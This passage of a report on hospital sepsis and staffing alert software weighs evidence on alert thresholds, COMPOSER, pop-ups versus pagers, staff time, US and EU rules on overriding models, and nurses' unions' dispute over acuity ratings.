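The usual calculation favors the lower threshold, but the fuller one favors the higher threshold because raising it halves the time staff spend on alerts. This result assumes that 40% of true alerts are news to staff at every level of risk, but staff may be more likely to miss patients with lower scores. If more than about 55% of the true alerts among the lower 60 were news to staff, the hospital should keep the lower threshold.

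Muting repeat alerts acts at the same point. Wong and colleagues recommend it for the new version of Epic's sepsis model, because only 2% to 4% of the scores above their threshold occurred in the four hours before sepsis began. But in the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting alerts for eight hours made the model worse at ranking patients. A hospital could reduce that risk by allowing a new alert during the muted period if the score rises sharply, though this rule would have to be tested separately.

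Muting an alert can also create work for staff. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit in Michigan where an alert kept returning until the nurse completed a screening form correctly. The unit had more than twice as many alerts as its staff wanted, and routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts.

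Hospitals can remove some alerts. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a hospital removed two types of drug warning, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. These were rule-based warnings, and 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, so the warnings may have had little effect in the first place. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists more selective methods, such as ranking alerts by severity or using machine learning to suppress those a prescriber usually rejects. So far, single-site studies have shown only that these methods are feasible.

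### COMPOSER, a model that can decline to predict

A model can also withhold a prediction when it has little basis for one. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, does this. COMPOSER condenses the patient's measurements and their timing into a short numerical summary, then compares the summary with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the summary is too unlike both groups, perhaps because many results are missing, the model labels the case "indeterminate". Otherwise, it calculates a risk score.

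In tests on past records from two health systems, COMPOSER withheld about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld.

The researchers report that COMPOSER produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models. Compared with Epic's commercial model, it reduced false alarms from 0.132 to 0.029 per patient-hour in intensive care, but only from 0.050 to 0.047 in the emergency department. In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER produced about 85% fewer false alarms than a simple neural network, yet its positive predictive value was 24.3%, compared with 23.0% for the network. Those two results are hard to reconcile unless the paper counted alarms differently for each.

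Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what staff should do about an indeterminate case. If the screen shows nothing, staff may take that as reassurance, as some nurses in Brisbane did when a patient's score was below the alert threshold.

Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. The alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to tell a physician. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and closed only 5.9% of them without replying. In more than half of the replies, the nurse said they would notify a physician immediately.

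After COMPOSER launched, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without it. The researchers equate this difference to 22 more survivors. But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. About nine more patients survived than would have at the earlier rate. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

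The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high given that the software issued only about 1,100 alerts in that period. If a quarter of them were for patients with sepsis, as in a later test of the same model, about 280 patients could have benefited directly, and the alerts would have had to save one in 13 of them. The launch may have made staff more attentive to sepsis in general, as Boussina and colleagues suggest. They had no comparison hospital over the same months and did not study patients who received an alert but did not have sepsis.

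Patients whose nurse promised to notify a physician received antibiotics almost seven hours sooner than those whose nurse suspected no infection. Nurses were more likely to call a physician about patients who looked infected, so the difference does not show that the call saved seven hours. Patients whose nurse replied that treatment or tests were already under way got antibiotics about as quickly as those whose nurse promised to call.

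A newer version of COMPOSER uses a language model for uncertain cases. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), a COMPOSER score of 0.75 or more triggered an alert directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searched the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then sent an alert only if sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggested a bacterial infection.

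Over six weeks in 2024, this raised the positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2% while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. In a unit with 20 patients, that would mean about four false alarms a day instead of 16. This is the largest improvement in alert quality among the remedies here. The language model used, Mixtral 8x7B, is now old. However, 18% of the 754 visits in the test involved sepsis, far more than in an ordinary emergency department, so the predictive value would probably be lower in everyday use. The study measured accuracy, so it is not yet known whether nurses respond better or patients benefit.

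### Pop-ups, icons and pages

Changing how an alert reaches staff affects whether anyone notices it. The best comparison of pop-ups with passive display used a model that predicts suicide attempts. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) randomized 596 visits to neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When the predicted risk was 2% or more, the clinician saw either a pop-up or only a line in the patient summary that opened the same message.

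Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the passive display. But they documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121 visits where the pop-up had led them to choose one. They documented assessments in 22% of pop-up visits and 4% of passive-display visits, compared with 8% the year before, when the clinics had neither display. A hospital that replaces pop-ups with passive icons to spare its staff may end up with a message that hardly anyone uses. The trial recorded no suicide attempts in either group within 30 days, so it can't show whether the extra assessments protected patients.

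Paging looks even more effective in *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, the study of 12 intensive care clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in 2015. They acknowledged 3% of 148 on-screen sepsis alerts and 51% of 156 text pages. The median delay was two minutes for pages and 274 minutes for on-screen alerts, though the on-screen figure comes from only five replies. However, the pages were simulated, while the on-screen alerts were real. Clinicians received at most three simulated pages per shift and knew they were part of a study, whereas the on-screen icon could remain for hours after they had started treatment.

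Another Mayo hospital tried both methods with real alerts. Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, randomly assigned alerts to be sent by pager, on screen or to a smartphone. The smartphone app failed every time, so its 22 alerts went to pagers instead, and the team stopped after 48 of a planned 240 alerts. Clinicians acknowledged all 48, in a median of 102 minutes by pager and about 170 on screen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had to log in to the health record to acknowledge an alert, and some probably treated the patient first. Together, the two studies weakly support using pagers, but they don't support the idea that a page gets a sick patient treated within two minutes.

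The evidence for paging is stronger when it reminds clinicians to complete care after they have recognized sepsis. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023) tested such reminders in alternating weeks. Once clinicians had confirmed that sepsis was likely, the software paged them if any recommended step was still missing as the three-hour deadline approached. Among 1,377 patients with missing steps, clinicians ordered the full set in time for 29.6% with the reminder and 21.1% without it. Death rates were almost identical (8.4% and 8.3%), though the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. About a third of patients stopped antibiotics within two days, so some of the additional treatment may have gone to people who did not need it.

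Such reminders don't have to interrupt physicians often. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* reports a pilot in which senior physicians received an average of 0.79 pages per shift. Physicians called the pages helpful in 87% of the 70 survey replies, but the pilot sent 371 pages, and physicians who disliked them may not have replied.

Feedback after treatment may also help. In June 2026, Clairyon (2026), the company that now sells COMPOSER, announced results from a randomized trial in which AI reviewed charts and gave physicians prompt feedback on their sepsis care. Compliance with the US quality measure was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it. The AI also replaces manual chart review. The announcement gives no results for patients' health.

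Alerts are a poor place to train staff. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a trial that put short lessons for nurses inside sepsis alerts. The alerts fired more than 30,000 times, but nurses opened the lessons only 30 times, and the lessons had no effect on how quickly patients received antibiotics.

### A nurse's check before the physician's

COMPOSER lets a nurse decide whether to escalate, and Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses do the same job more thoroughly. Hatfield (2025), in *How a Sepsis Protocol Is Changing Care Delivery for ED Nurses*, reports a shorter version at Our Lady of the Lake Health in Louisiana, which replaced sepsis pop-ups with two questions: is the patient's mental state altered, and does the nurse suspect an infection? The answers help determine whether to start the sepsis protocol.

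The chief nursing officer credits the protocol and a new eight-minute blood test with a 39% fall in sepsis deaths. Because the hospital introduced both, and the account has no comparison group, the figure is weak evidence that the protocol's questions reduced deaths. The questions do have an advantage over a score, because they draw on information that only a person at the bedside can supply.

A randomized trial called SEPTIC should show more directly who ought to receive a sepsis alert. Its inpatient record (Syfrah, 2023) describes four groups, in which alerts go to no one, the nurse, the prescribing clinician, or both. The alerts follow fixed criteria such as temperature and pulse, so the trial does not test a forecasting model. In the group without alerts, the software records when an alert would have appeared but does not display it. The main outcome is whether the patient gets two blood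 cultures, a lactate test and a new antibiotic within three hours of the actual or unshown alert.

The inpatient part enrolled 12,284 patients and ended in July 2024. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* covers another 25,668 and is also complete. The researchers published a protocol in August 2025 but do not seem to have reported results for either part.

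The trials reported so far have had mixed results. Critical Care Reviews summarizes SCREEN, a 2025 trial in Saudi Arabia that introduced visible sepsis alerts, based on a simple rule, ward by ward in random order. Patients on wards where nurses and physicians could see the alerts had a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days than patients on wards where the alerts were silent. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a similar trial, by Scott and colleagues, of a machine learning alert for septic shock, in which about 39% of patients received early treatment both with and without the alert.

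The same review describes a study by Gallo and colleagues of a deterioration score that prompted a nurse and a physician to discuss a patient whose score crossed a threshold. They compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. Escalations of care were 10.4 percentage points less common among the patients just above it. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, but it supports using alerts to prompt a discussion between clinicians.

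Notifying a pharmacist also seems to help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a randomized project with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The project tested the flag and the notification together, so the pharmacist's share of the gain is unknown.

### Paying for the time

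None of these changes gives staff more time, so they do little about forced departures. Giving staff paid time to handle alerts would help, and a small amount can be enough when alerts are rare. San Diego's two emergency departments received about 235 COMPOSER alerts a month. If each took 15 minutes, they would need about 59 staff hours a month, roughly a third of a full-time post. But somebody has to be available at all hours, as at Kaiser Permanente.

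A hospital can also send the alert straight to its rapid response team. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues in which a high score on Epic's deterioration model automatically triggered a call to the team. Mortality was lower with the automatic calls, and the team turned out more often. A busy nurse no longer has to decide whether to call, but the team needs time for the additional visits.

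No trial has kept the alert the same and varied only the staff time available to answer it. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the benefit at Kaiser Permanente came from the model and how much from the nurses.

For staffing forecasts, the equivalent remedy is surge pay high enough to bring people in. In the earlier example, a surge nurse cost $90 an hour, an unfilled place did $180 worth of harm, and the manager found somebody half the time, for an average cost of $135. Suppose the hospital raises the rate to $120. The average cost is

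share filled × 120 + (1 − share filled) × 180

which equals $135 when the share filled is 75%. The raise is worthwhile only if it fills more than three requests in four, up from two. There seems to be no published test of the higher short-notice pay that Hu and colleagues suggested. A hospital could run one by varying the bonus at random between days and recording how many nurses it asked and how many came.

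Modi argues that hospitals should put some of the gains from AI back into staffing, but offers no data on hospitals that have done it.

### What the rules require

Official rules mostly cover what a developer must disclose and whether a person can intervene. They contain much less about whether staff use a model or how much work it creates.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance treated software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device. The agency's January 2026 revision gives more latitude to software that offers a single recommendation whose reasoning the clinician can check. The guidance sets out which products the agency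 regulates, but doesn't require developers or hospitals to report override rates or staff workload.

A separate federal rule from 2024, HTI-1, covers certified health record software. Since January 2025, developers who supply predictive models with such software have had to show users 31 facts about each model, including its intended use and how they tested it. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping this requirement. The 2024 rule also requires the software to be able to collect users' feedback on some rule-based alerts and export it along with the action they took. This provision does not cover predictive models, and the rule does not require hospitals to publish override rates or measure workload for either alerts or models.

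The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the strongest rules on overrides. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output, and must help those people stay aware of automation bias. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it, and must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. A sepsis model that needs outside assessment as a medical device would count as high-risk, but a forecast of tomorrow's emergency arrivals probably would not.

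Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Either way, they do not yet bind hospitals in late 2026. Once they do, hospitals will have to let staff override a model, but the Act does not require hospitals to report how often staff do so or how long oversight takes. The word "support" could be read to include enough time for oversight, though the Act sets no minimum.

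DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers early studies of AI decision support in live use. Researchers who follow it should report how far users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from it, and how the system changed their workflow. The guideline is voluntary and does not require a count of staff minutes. Studies of a model's accuracy follow a different guideline, TRIPOD+AI. Wong and colleagues used it for their study of Epic's model, which is one reason a careful paper on a live alert can leave out how staff responded.

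Compliance can also be a poor measure of usefulness. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital meet regulations or respond to safety events. Clinicians who received the alerts judged them by whether they changed treatment and improved patients' outcomes.

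### The dispute over overruling acuity software

Nurses' unions want more than the option to decline an alert. They are mainly concerned about software that rates acuity (how much care each patient needs), because managers can use the ratings to decide how many nurses a ward gets. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, argues that a nurse's professional judgement should override these ratings.

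In 2024, the union published a survey of more than 2,300 nurses. About half said their employer used software to rate acuity from health records, and 69% of those said the ratings did not match their own assessments. The union was campaigning on the issue at the time, and the respondents were not a random sample of American nurses, so the figures cannot show how common the problem is nationally. A mismatch also does not show whether the nurse or the software was right. Meredith and colleagues suspected that some English nurses overstated patients' needs to get more staff, and hospitals have a financial reason to prefer lower ratings.

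Hospitals also appeal to judgement. The American Hospital Association opposes legally fixed nurse-to-patient ratios, arguing that staffing should adapt to patients' needs and nurses' experience. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the bedside nurse's or the manager's judgement should count. Vendors tend to leave that choice to the hospital. Clairyon, for instance, describes its products as "decision support tools", which implies that someone else makes the decision.

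A formal right to overrule the software may change little in practice if each override requires extra paperwork, which Modi wants hospitals to avoid. Even without the paperwork, a nurse who corrects a patient's rating from "stable" to "needs close observation" changes only the rating unless the hospital can send another nurse.
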